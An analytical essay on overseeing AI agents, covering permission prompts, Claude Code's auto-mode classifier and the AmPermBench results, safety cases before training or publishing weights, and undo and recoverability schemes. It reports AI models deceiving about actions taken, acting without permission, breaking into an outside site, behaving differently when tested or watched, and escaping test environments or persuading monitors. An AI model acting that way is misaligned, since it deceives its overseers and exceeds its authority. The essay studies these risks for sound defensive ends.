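Approval fatigue is the tendency, after many similar requests, to approve without looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had told the agent to stop asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect, so even an attentive user could not have judged it.

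Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone does not prove carelessness, because if nearly all the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic compares the rate with how users respond when Claude presents a plan for approval, which they reject 39% of the time. But rejecting a plan is often just a way to ask for a different one, and a plan gives a programmer much more to disagree with than a command to list some files. The comparison shows that users do read and push back on some requests, but it doesn't show how many of the commands they approve are dangerous.

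*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against treating repeated approvals as consent to future actions, because those approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. It suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. This would let a tired reviewer save her attention for irreversible actions, such as deleting data that has no backup.

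More review can make a company less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can let more harm through because the reviewer starts approving everything. The argument comes from a model of fatigue rather than from observing people. Yan's experiment gives it little support, since people who saw 10 prompts did no better than people who saw 18, but 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

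### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

An AI reviewer does not get tired, and it can examine every action at any hour. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. Anthropic made it the default on its individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) it has since become the built-in starting mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most other Claude apps on several plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes an action can take:

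1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules permit.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because programmers can review them later in the version history.
3. A classifier, which is itself a Claude model, examines everything else, including commands to the operating system, web requests and actions in outside services.

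The classifier works in two stages. The first is fast, answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the case before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action.

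The classifier has more than twenty rules for what to block, such as deleting large amounts of stored data, disabling logs or sending private data outside. It must also decide whether the user authorised the particular action. A request to "clean up my branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project, does not authorise deleting them all in one batch. Auto mode therefore also relies on a written list, but a model interprets it. When the classifier blocks something, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person decides.

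In Anthropic's early tests, adding the second stage blocked fewer safe actions but allowed more dangerous ones. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of safe actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its authority, the share of dangerous actions allowed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the two stages together could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. A programmer who makes hundreds of harmless calls an hour would probably accept this trade-off. A company that makes three irreversible payments a day might prefer the stricter first stage, since it could resolve a false refusal with a phone call.

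### Anthropic's test of people against the classifier

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but they thought the study was about coding, not their approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved.

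The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, hardly more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

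Anthropic was studying its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the product the default. The testers had no stake in the code and knew they were in a test environment. A programmer whose own project was at risk might have read more carefully. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands or say whether Anthropic had used similar ones to develop the classifier. It also does not say how many safe commands each side blocked, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

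The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but the announcement does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. The testers who had already handled 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

These weaknesses can't easily explain a gap of 800 to 6. The gap shows that routine approval by people with little at stake offers almost no protection, even against obvious danger. We can't infer from it how the classifier compares with an expert who reviews one important change to her own system.

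The human rates also vary a great deal between studies:

| Study | Reviewers | Bad cases per reviewer | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 in 12 requests | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 20 volunteers | 6 in 12 requests | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 non-programmers | 7 in 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 36 programmers | 2 in 6 tasks | 39.4% |
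| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |

People caught the smallest share of bad cases where those cases were rarest. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause, but it is plausible, because someone who sees a bad request half the time has good reason to look for the next one. Bad requests are probably rarer still in ordinary work, so the higher rates in the table likely overstate how well human reviewers perform there.

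Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions avoid the experiment's artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. A model rather than a person graded the harm, and it may have been Claude-based.

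### A test with ambiguous instructions

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, obtained a very different result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They built a benchmark called AmPermBench to test whether auto mode keeps an agent within the user's instructions. Its 128 prompts cover four kinds of routine maintenance: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. In one prompt, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds similar jobs the agent must leave alone. The prompts vary in how specific they are, how many items they cover and how serious a mistake would be. For each prompt, a fixed rule determines which items the user has authorised the agent to touch.

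The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unsafe because they affected items outside the user's authority. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). This rate is a share of unsafe actions, not of prompts. Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions (19.8%).

Part of the 81.0% comes from actions the classifier never examined. Edits inside the project folder run without review, and 93 of the 253 actions were such edits, because the test environments kept job records and stored files there. Of the 160 actions it did examine, the classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. One of the four tasks, removing stored files, also accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without that task, the overall miss rate would be about 64%.

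Auto mode was more cautious in high-risk settings than in low-risk ones, but no better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones. It allowed 74.7% of unsafe actions in high-risk settings, down from 88.1% in low-risk settings, and blocked 34.8% of safe actions, up from 9.2%. It made little difference over whole tasks. The agent completed 29.7% of tasks safely without auto mode and 32.8% with it.

A Claude model decided which actions were unsafe by applying the fixed rule to each. A person independently checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. The larger limitations are that they invented the tasks to be hard, used one agent model and ran each prompt once.

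### Why the two results differ

Anthropic's study used clearly dangerous commands, which a reviewer can recognise from the command itself. In AmPermBench, a command to cancel a job looks ordinary, and is wrong only because the job belongs to somebody else. Recognising this danger requires information about who owns the job, and the classifier does not see the tool results that might contain it. Anthropic also found that in most of the misses it examined among its 52 real cases, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

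The studies also counted different things. Anthropic changed one prompt per session, so every dangerous command reached the classifier. Ji and colleagues counted everything the agent did, including edits that auto mode lets through by design. They also tested the April 2026 version. Anthropic says it later strengthened the classifier, and that the miss rate on deliberately hostile cases fell from 12% to 7% after changes prompted by tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Part of the gap may therefore have closed, but these studies report no AmPermBench results for the newer version.

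AmPermBench doesn't compare the classifier with human reviewers. The owner of the jobs might well recognise a colleague's job in the list, but a paid tester would have no way to know whose it was, and might do worse than the classifier. So we can't conclude from the 81.0% that people should do the reviewing instead.

The supplier payment is much closer to the cases in AmPermBench than to a clearly dangerous command, because nothing in the request shows who owns the account. The finance manager's screen would show her no more than the classifier receives, so she has an advantage only if she takes the time to find out who the owner is.

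Both kinds of reviewer seem to improve when they receive facts from outside the agent. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved fewer bad requests when they saw the agent's history. Anthropic now gives its classifier the current state of a code project before a command that could discard unsaved work, and tells it whether an upload's destination is public or private. Each change moves the reviewer closer to Salfeld-Nebgen's design, in which sources supply the facts and the reviewer decides what they mean for the action.

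### Which actions people should still review

Anthropic does not claim that its classifier should replace people everywhere. In the announcement that made auto mode the default, it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This division of work is reasonable because irreversible calls appear to be rare enough that a person who reviewed only those could spend several minutes on each and phone someone when necessary.

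But fewer prompts are not enough. In Yan's experiment, the AI model removed almost half of the prompts and referred every case of overreach to people, who still approved 46% of those cases. A reviewer who receives a short list may assume that the software has already dealt with anything serious. The company would need to tell her why a request has reached her, which facts nobody has confirmed, and whether anyone can reverse the action.

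A company could also measure how well its reviewer does by using Anthropic's planted command as a routine check. It could occasionally insert a harmless request that she should refuse, such as a payment to a fictitious account that the system would never send, and record whether she stops it. The same requests would test an AI reviewer, which may share blind spots with the agent if both come from the same developer. None of these experiments tested the arrangement that Anthropic recommends, in which somebody responsible for a live system reviews a few serious changes to it.

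## The view that developers should make a safety case first

Supporters of safety cases want a developer to write down beforehand why it believes a decision is safe, so that other people can look for mistakes in its reasoning. The decision might be whether to publish a model's weights, or whether to keep training a model that has tools. No existing record can settle either question, so checks such as confirming who owns a bank account or phoning a supplier don't help much.

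### Which of a developer's decisions are irreversible

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which discusses how developers of the most capable models could justify their decisions, counts publishing a model's weights as one of many degrees of deployment. Another is to keep the weights private and let customers use the model through an interface. If a model behind an interface turns out to help people write attack software, the developer can prevent further harm by switching it off, adding a filter or banning the users, though this won't repair the harm already done. The developer can't take any of these steps with copies of weights it has published.

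A training run seems reversible, because the developer can stop it at any time and delete the result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones.

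But a model that has tools during training or testing can affect other people's computers. The pause followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Stopping the agents could not undo the break-in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls training without live internet access the responsible approach. If the model stays cut off from the internet, stopping a training run comes much closer to undoing its effects.

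Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that a model too dangerous to release is dangerous as soon as it exists, because somebody may steal and deploy it. Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones, so a developer that waits until release to ask whether a model is safe may have taken the irreversible risk months earlier, when it trained the model.

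### A claim, an argument and evidence

Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A very small one, for a training run, might look like this:

- **Claim:** No agent in this run will alter a computer outside the company.
- **Argument:** An agent can reach an outside computer only through the network, and the network has no route out. If a route did open, a monitor would stop the run before an agent could use it.
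- **Evidence:** Records of two weeks in which the company's strongest models searched for a route and found none, and the results of 20 drills in which staff opened a route on purpose and timed the monitor.

Suppose the monitor took four minutes to stop the run in a typical drill. An agent could use an open route within seconds, so the drill results would undermine the argument even though they are accurate. Or suppose an employee sometimes copies agent-written programs to a laptop outside the network. An agent would then not need a route through the network. In both cases, a reviewer using a checklist would still mark the network as sealed and the monitor as working.

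The main reason to prefer an argument to a checklist is that the developer must explain why what it did was enough, as well as record what it did. The prescribing rule that omitted the dose passed every item on its checklist, but anyone who had to write down why those items made a prescription safe would have had a better chance of noticing the gap. The advantage is larger for AI models because each new one may be able to do things that the author of an older checklist never considered. The drawback is that only a competent reader can tell whether an argument is sound, whereas software can apply a checklist.

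Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of a full-length safety argument. Its case about misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) has eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not detected is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic's safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If, for illustration, the first phrase meant a 2% chance and the second 60%, the remaining risk would be as high as 0.8% (2% × 40%). Most of the reassurance comes from the first of these claims, so critics should focus on challenging it.

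Anthropic supports that claim with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, its review of how it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. The report rates undetected misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line alone, and reaches "very unlikely" by combining them. Combining them is reasonable if the lines can fail separately. But if models recognise tests and behave well during them, both the current tests and the experience with earlier models could be misleading. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

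The report also treats reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately, and it claims that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat, an assumption that a checklist would have left unstated. The blogger thezvi relates in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned the method of an Anthropic Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. METR could dispute the method while accepting the conclusion because the argument was written out.

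### What OpenAI wants shown before training continues

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has seen before.

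The guidelines ask for evidence on several points, and nearly all of it comes from inside the company:

| What the documents should show | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Training does not reward bad behaviour | AI agents and staff who review the training tasks and the scoring |
| Good behaviour in tests is genuine | Alignment tests, with a record of how often the model recognises a test |
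| Agents cannot leave their test environment | Repeated attempts to break out, some by versions of the model in training |
| Somebody would notice bad behaviour in time | Live monitoring, with alerts to a person on call |
| The argument has no obvious hole | A colleague's written dissent |

The attempts to break out have a weakness that penetration tests of ordinary computer systems don't, because one of the attackers is the model in training, which the environment must contain. If that model held back, the environment would look more secure than it is. Attacks by people or other models would help, because they don't depend on that model's cooperation.

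According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a team member who did not write the safety case must look for flaws in it and give a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. The leader in charge of the run is responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident. Auditors should get enough access to check the safety case.

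Giving each leader a veto makes false approvals less likely but false refusals more likely. This seems like the right tradeoff when a false approval could do lasting harm and a refusal usually delays the action by weeks. But three vetoes protect less than they appear to if all three leaders read the same document and none has time to check the evidence behind it. The dissent matters because it gives them a second document, written by someone assigned to disagree.

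OpenAI's guidelines also account for the possibility that a safety case stops being valid. The company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a new security flaw that may undermine the safety case. An unanswered priority alert should also pause the run automatically. In August, Help Net Security reported a similar rule for suspected breaches of critical security boundaries, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That delay may still be too long if an agent has already escaped.

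The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, either inside the company or to customers. OpenAI's November post describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and from there to the public. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) had already described an alignment evaluation that was required before OpenAI's employees could use its Astra model more widely.

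### Anthropic's reports and goals

Anthropic organises its evidence differently from OpenAI, whose documents concern one training run and should exist before it continues. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, relies on Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Under version 3.0, the company committed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A scheduled report can describe the company's overall risk better, but months may pass between a decision and the public argument for it. Anthropic also conducts an internal review before its own staff use a new model, which partly makes up for this delay.

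The two companies' documents also differ in what happens when the evidence is inadequate. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company would pause the run. GovAI reports that once Anthropic's models can automate enough AI research, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy commits the company to pursue the relevant Roadmap goals. But Anthropic describes those goals as "no hard commitments", so it could miss them without breaking the policy. Nathan Calvin's criticism, one of several that thezvi lists, is that version 3 gave up Anthropic's promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about the risk.

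Some of the goals are precise enough to serve as conditions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one for its safeguards against helping people make chemical or biological weapons. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic's internal method for finding ways around these safeguards had to match the combined results of all participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such workarounds. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete on October 6. The outsiders' results are a real benchmark, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged whether it had met it. Meeting the goal also doesn't show that the safeguards have no weaknesses, because it concerns only how well Anthropic can find them.

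Anthropic has slowed down without a binding promise to do so. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had raised the standard it wanted to meet first, including the protection of its weights against theft. The check therefore comes before the model exists, as Westover's point about theft suggests it should. But Anthropic set the standard and could lower it. Amodei himself wants a law that would require risk assessments before training and allow regulators to block the training.

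### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, because of the company's own test results. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse in two ways. It was more deceptive about which actions it had taken. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. An agent with both faults might make an unauthorised payment and then report that it had not.

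The decision shows that a developer's own evidence can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that this would happen when the developer badly wanted the release. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so OpenAI already had a strong product on sale. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the new model would not have been good for users, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons not to release it. OpenAI also hoped to train later models from the same base model, so much of the work would still be useful.

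OpenAI seems to have released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on weaker evidence. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that the model recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. In her account, the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Rodriguez hosts a podcast sympathetic to slowing AI down, and she only briefly summarises what the testers said. OpenAI could also answer that it does not rely on the model's good behaviour alone, because it monitors the model and limits what it can access.

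If her account is right, OpenAI withheld a model when tests found bad behaviour and released one when tests were inconclusive. The two situations would be alike under a safety case, because the developer has to show that the model is safe enough. Inconclusive tests don't show that, so the rest of the argument would have to be strong enough without them.

### What a safety case for published weights would need

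If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra through its own services and then found the faults, it could have withdrawn the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, and it also loses several protections that other safety cases rely on. It can't monitor what people do with their copies or control which tools they connect, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. So evidence that the model refuses to help with an attack is weak evidence of what a determined person could get from it.

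The claim therefore has to be about the worst that people could do with the model after modifying it. A developer might argue that even then the model would be unable to help much with a grave attack, or that it would add little to what people can already get elsewhere. To test the first argument, the developer could try to make its own model as dangerous as possible in a secure setting and ask specialists in weapons or computer security to judge the result. To test the second, it would need a fair comparison with models whose weights are already public, since the owner of a private model can still withdraw it.

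Both arguments get weaker with time. Two years after publication, somebody may find a better way to retrain the model, or connect it to tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. Such a discovery would be grounds for pausing a training run, but once the weights are published, the developer can only warn people. A developer can reduce this problem by offering the model through an interface before publishing the weights, since it would see some of the misuse while it could still respond. But users of the interface cannot retrain the model freely, so the trial would reveal only part of the danger.

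Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues that open models help with cybersecurity and suit customers who must keep their data on their own machines. He doesn't want frontier safety rules to become "open-weights policy by another name", and says most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. That is a good reason not to require an expensive safety case for weak models, but not a good reason to exempt every model that isn't among the best, because Lehane also expects open models to approach today's frontier. The tenth-best model of 2027 could be more dangerous than the best model of 2026. Whether a model needs a safety case should depend on what it can do, which is also the basis Lehane wants for national rules.

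### The case against safety cases

Westover criticises proposals under which a company must argue convincingly that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if auditors are not convinced. His most serious objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects such models to go ahead anyway, because the arguments will rest on judgement and the pressure to continue will be strong. He thinks auditors will accept weak arguments, and companies will carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

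OpenAI concedes part of this in its comparison with aviation and nuclear power. thezvi concedes more. He thinks the full list of guidelines would be far better than current practice but would not add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. A partial case can still expose an error that nobody would otherwise have looked for. The danger is that people treat it as complete, and a developer could reduce that danger by stating which claims the case cannot support.

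There is some evidence of the pressure Westover describes. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's safety framework, as revised in 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned because he thought the company was not careful enough as it hurried between launches. The Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* also reports the company's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The pauses of 2026 support that reply, but Robinson knew how the company prepared its safety reports, and his complaint suggests that a developer can produce such reports without taking enough care.

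Confirmation bias makes this worse, because a team that has spent months preparing a run and must now argue that it is safe will tend to notice evidence that supports its conclusion. OpenAI's dissent report addresses this directly, but it works only if the dissenter has the time, access and freedom to say that the run should stop. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that this could discourage colleagues from speaking openly. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the company's response that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part. Even if that is true, a colleague asked to write the next dissent may wonder whether those concerns played a part. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes how OpenAI has since arranged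 for outside assessors to test some claims.

Westover also objects that a check before deployment may come too late. Making the safety case before training, as OpenAI now proposes and Amodei wants the law to require, answers much of this objection. If the company's security is so poor that a competitor can steal its methods, however, an earlier case helps only if it also covers security. Westover also warns that companies may avoid tests in which a model could misbehave, because a bad result would block the model. A rule that penalised only bad results would encourage this, so a safety case should also fail when an important test is missing.

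He prefers limits that need less judgement, such as a rule that no company may use a model for AI research until six months after making it. Somebody could check compliance against dated records, much as Salfeld-Nebgen's gate checks a signed fact. But the rule would delay a harmless model as long as a dangerous one.

Westover's longer-term proposal depends far more on judgement. He wants countries to attempt an international ban on AI development until there is a science of how to build powerful AI safely. Someone would have to certify that this science existed, and developers would have a strong interest in doing so. A government could attest that it had agreed to lift the ban, but its agreement would not make the science valid. Independent scientists would be the best source, provided they had tested the theory's predictions on models whose behaviour they did not already know. Even they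 could show only that the theory had worked on models weaker than the ones the ban was meant to prevent.

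## The view that actions should be made undoable, small or forbidden

An attestation, a reviewer's approval and a safety case all have to be right before the action happens, but often they aren't. The prescribing rule left out the dose, and the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands. Some engineers would therefore put less effort into collecting evidence and more into preventing mistakes or limiting the harm they do.

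The best argument for this view is that a remedy can work whatever caused the mistake. Rule writers have to foresee each way an action could go wrong, but a backup restores a deleted file whether the agent misread the request, a thief tricked it or a source signed a false record.

*Revisable by Design* adds that a cleverer agent can't unsend an email or reverse a settled payment. Undoing such actions becomes easier only if somebody changes the tools or the order of work, for instance by adding a way to cancel or leaving irreversible steps until last. An agent organising a conference could reserve rooms and draft every invitation before sending any, so that a late change of date would be easy to handle. The paper's proof follows almost directly from its definitions, so the proof states the view clearly but adds no independent evidence for it. A cleverer agent would also make fewer mistakes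 that need undoing.

### Saving the earlier state

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a personal AI agent whose reasoning runs separately from the software that carries out its actions. Before that software overwrites or deletes a file or changes a setting, it saves a complete copy of what was there. The agent can't alter the copy, and the user can restore it with a command. By default the system keeps 100 copies, for up to 30 days.

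The system keeps at most 100 copies, so if an agent overwrote 300 files in an afternoon, the system might discard the first 200 copies before anybody noticed. Fokou acknowledges that the system does not inspect the contents of a script before running it, so a script might delete files without triggering a copy. Saved copies cannot reverse sent emails or changes to other companies' systems, for which Fokou recommends human approval.

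Fokou tested the system with 280 harmful actions, and it blocked 277 in its default configuration. The tests did not measure whether a user could recover from the three that got through.

### Delays, test payments and caps

A delay gives people time to notice a mistake before it takes effect, as with Railway's 48-hour wait before a deletion becomes final. The manufacturer could schedule its $240,000 payment for the following afternoon and phone the supplier in the meantime. The delay won't prevent the theft if nobody checks the payment before it goes out.

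*Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, a newsletter article, suggests sending a tiny payment before the full one. In its example, an agent paying workers in a digital currency has the right address for a worker but sends the money over the wrong blockchain, where the worker can't reach it. The usual checks miss the mistake because the amount is normal, the address is on the approved list, and a simulated payment succeeds. If the agent had first sent a few cents and waited for the worker to confirm receipt through a separate trusted channel, it would have discovered the mistake with only those few cents at risk.

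A test payment would help much less with the supplier's new bank account. The thief would receive the one dollar and, if the agent emailed to ask whether it had arrived, would say yes. The test works only if a clerk phones the supplier on the old number, and then the call provides most of the evidence. The article warns that a test that succeeds when the real payment would fail is worse than no test, because it creates false confidence.

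A cap limits how much a mistake can cost, but a cap on each payment does not limit the total. The article describes an agent that buys data from other services for tiny sums. If the data are out of date but look plausible, the agent may keep buying them without any single payment exceeding the cap.

Companies can budget for an agent's mistaken payments, as they already do for fraud, if the errors are independent. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments of $100, each with a 1% chance of going to the wrong recipient. The company should expect to lose about $1,000 and would rarely lose more than $2,000. If instead there is a 1% chance that one wrong entry in the agent's records misdirects every payment, the average loss is still $1,000, but the company loses $100,000 when the error occurs. A daily limit on total spending would contain this loss, but it would also stop legitimate payments once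 the agent reached it.

### Withholding a power

A company can prevent some mistakes by never giving the agent the power to make them. If the accounts agent could pay suppliers but had no tool for changing their bank details, no email could get it to redirect the $240,000. But a person would then have to change the details, and that person could also be fooled, as Baltimore's employees were.

Fokou's system temporarily withholds tools from an agent. It sorts tools into groups, and the agent can use only the groups loaded for its current task, so an agent summarising a document may have no tools at all. But the main agent chooses which groups to load, so an attacker who controlled it could make it load more. The restriction is firmer for the helper agents it creates, which receive a fixed set of tools and cannot load others.

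Withholding a power from an agent also blocks every legitimate use of that power. A company would lose little by preventing its accounts agent from deleting backups, but it would lose most of the agent's value by preventing it from making payments.

### Searching for a way back

A more selective gate would allow an action if somebody could reverse it and block it otherwise. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe software that searches for a way to reverse each change an agent proposes. A person first writes down how the agent's tools relate to one another and assigns each entry a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which expresses confidence in it. The software then scores the proposed change:

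| What the entry says about the action | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | *w* |
| It can be reversed while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool makes up for it at some loss, such as a cancellation fee | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system, such as an email | 0 |

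The gate blocks any action that scores below 0.80. If *w* is 0.95 and reversing a booking loses 0.10, the score is 0.855 and the booking goes ahead. If reversing it loses 0.20, the score is 0.76 and the gate blocks the booking. When reversing an action takes several steps, the whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. They used six models and attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and business. The average task score was higher with the gate than without it in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, four of the weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. On shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

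The shop results show why irreversibility alone is a poor reason to refuse an action. The gate often blocked returns and exchanges because they have effects outside the system, but a customer who asks to return a pair of shoes usually does want to return them. Kang and colleagues also built a version that prompts the customer to confirm instead of refusing, which would suit a shop better. Their surviving records were too inconsistent to show how well it worked.

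Even the airline gains may not have come from the search, since a weak agent may do better simply by making fewer changes. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues set the gate to accept only exact reversals. The airline's entries contained none, so the gate blocked nearly every change, yet the tested model's score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version.

The task score does not measure harm. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked actions as harmful or harmless, or carried out the proposed reversals to see whether they worked. So although POLAR can give a reason for blocking an action, there is no evidence yet that it prevents more harm than a gate that refuses almost everything.

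### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi propose a simpler approach, in which a company looks up each tool in a registry that says how far anyone can recover from its use. Their 536 tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each tool belongs to one of five classes, and each class has a suggested policy:

| Class | What recovery requires | What the agent may do | Tools |
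|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act alone | 333 |
| R1, restorable | A saved earlier state that the agent or its user can put back, with no outsider having seen the change | Act, then tell someone | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand | 18 |
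| R3, hard to recover | A person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 |

The class can depend on how the agent uses the tool. For example, a rule may move a database command to a lower class if the command only reads data. An unclassified tool counts as irreversible unless a trusted label gives it another class, so an omission leads to a request for approval rather than an unnoticed loss.

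The ratings are drafts, and there is good reason to doubt some of them. The protocol lets a tool's maker label it as, for instance, read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and the result differed from the registry's rating for 118 (24.5%). The labels placed 85 of these closer to irreversible than the registry did and 33 further away. Some disagreement was inevitable, because the translation never produces R2.

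If a company relied on the makers' labels, its agent could use 20 tools without the approval that the registry would require, and would need approval for 41 others that the registry would let it use without asking. The comparison does not establish whether the labels or the registry are right in either case.

Sufi's review of the registry, in which 75 of 148 ratings matched, does not establish it either. Sufi co-authored the study and approved 139 of the ratings in batches from an AI model's suggestions. The review also included every R1 and R2 tool, so the share that matched is not an estimate for the whole registry.

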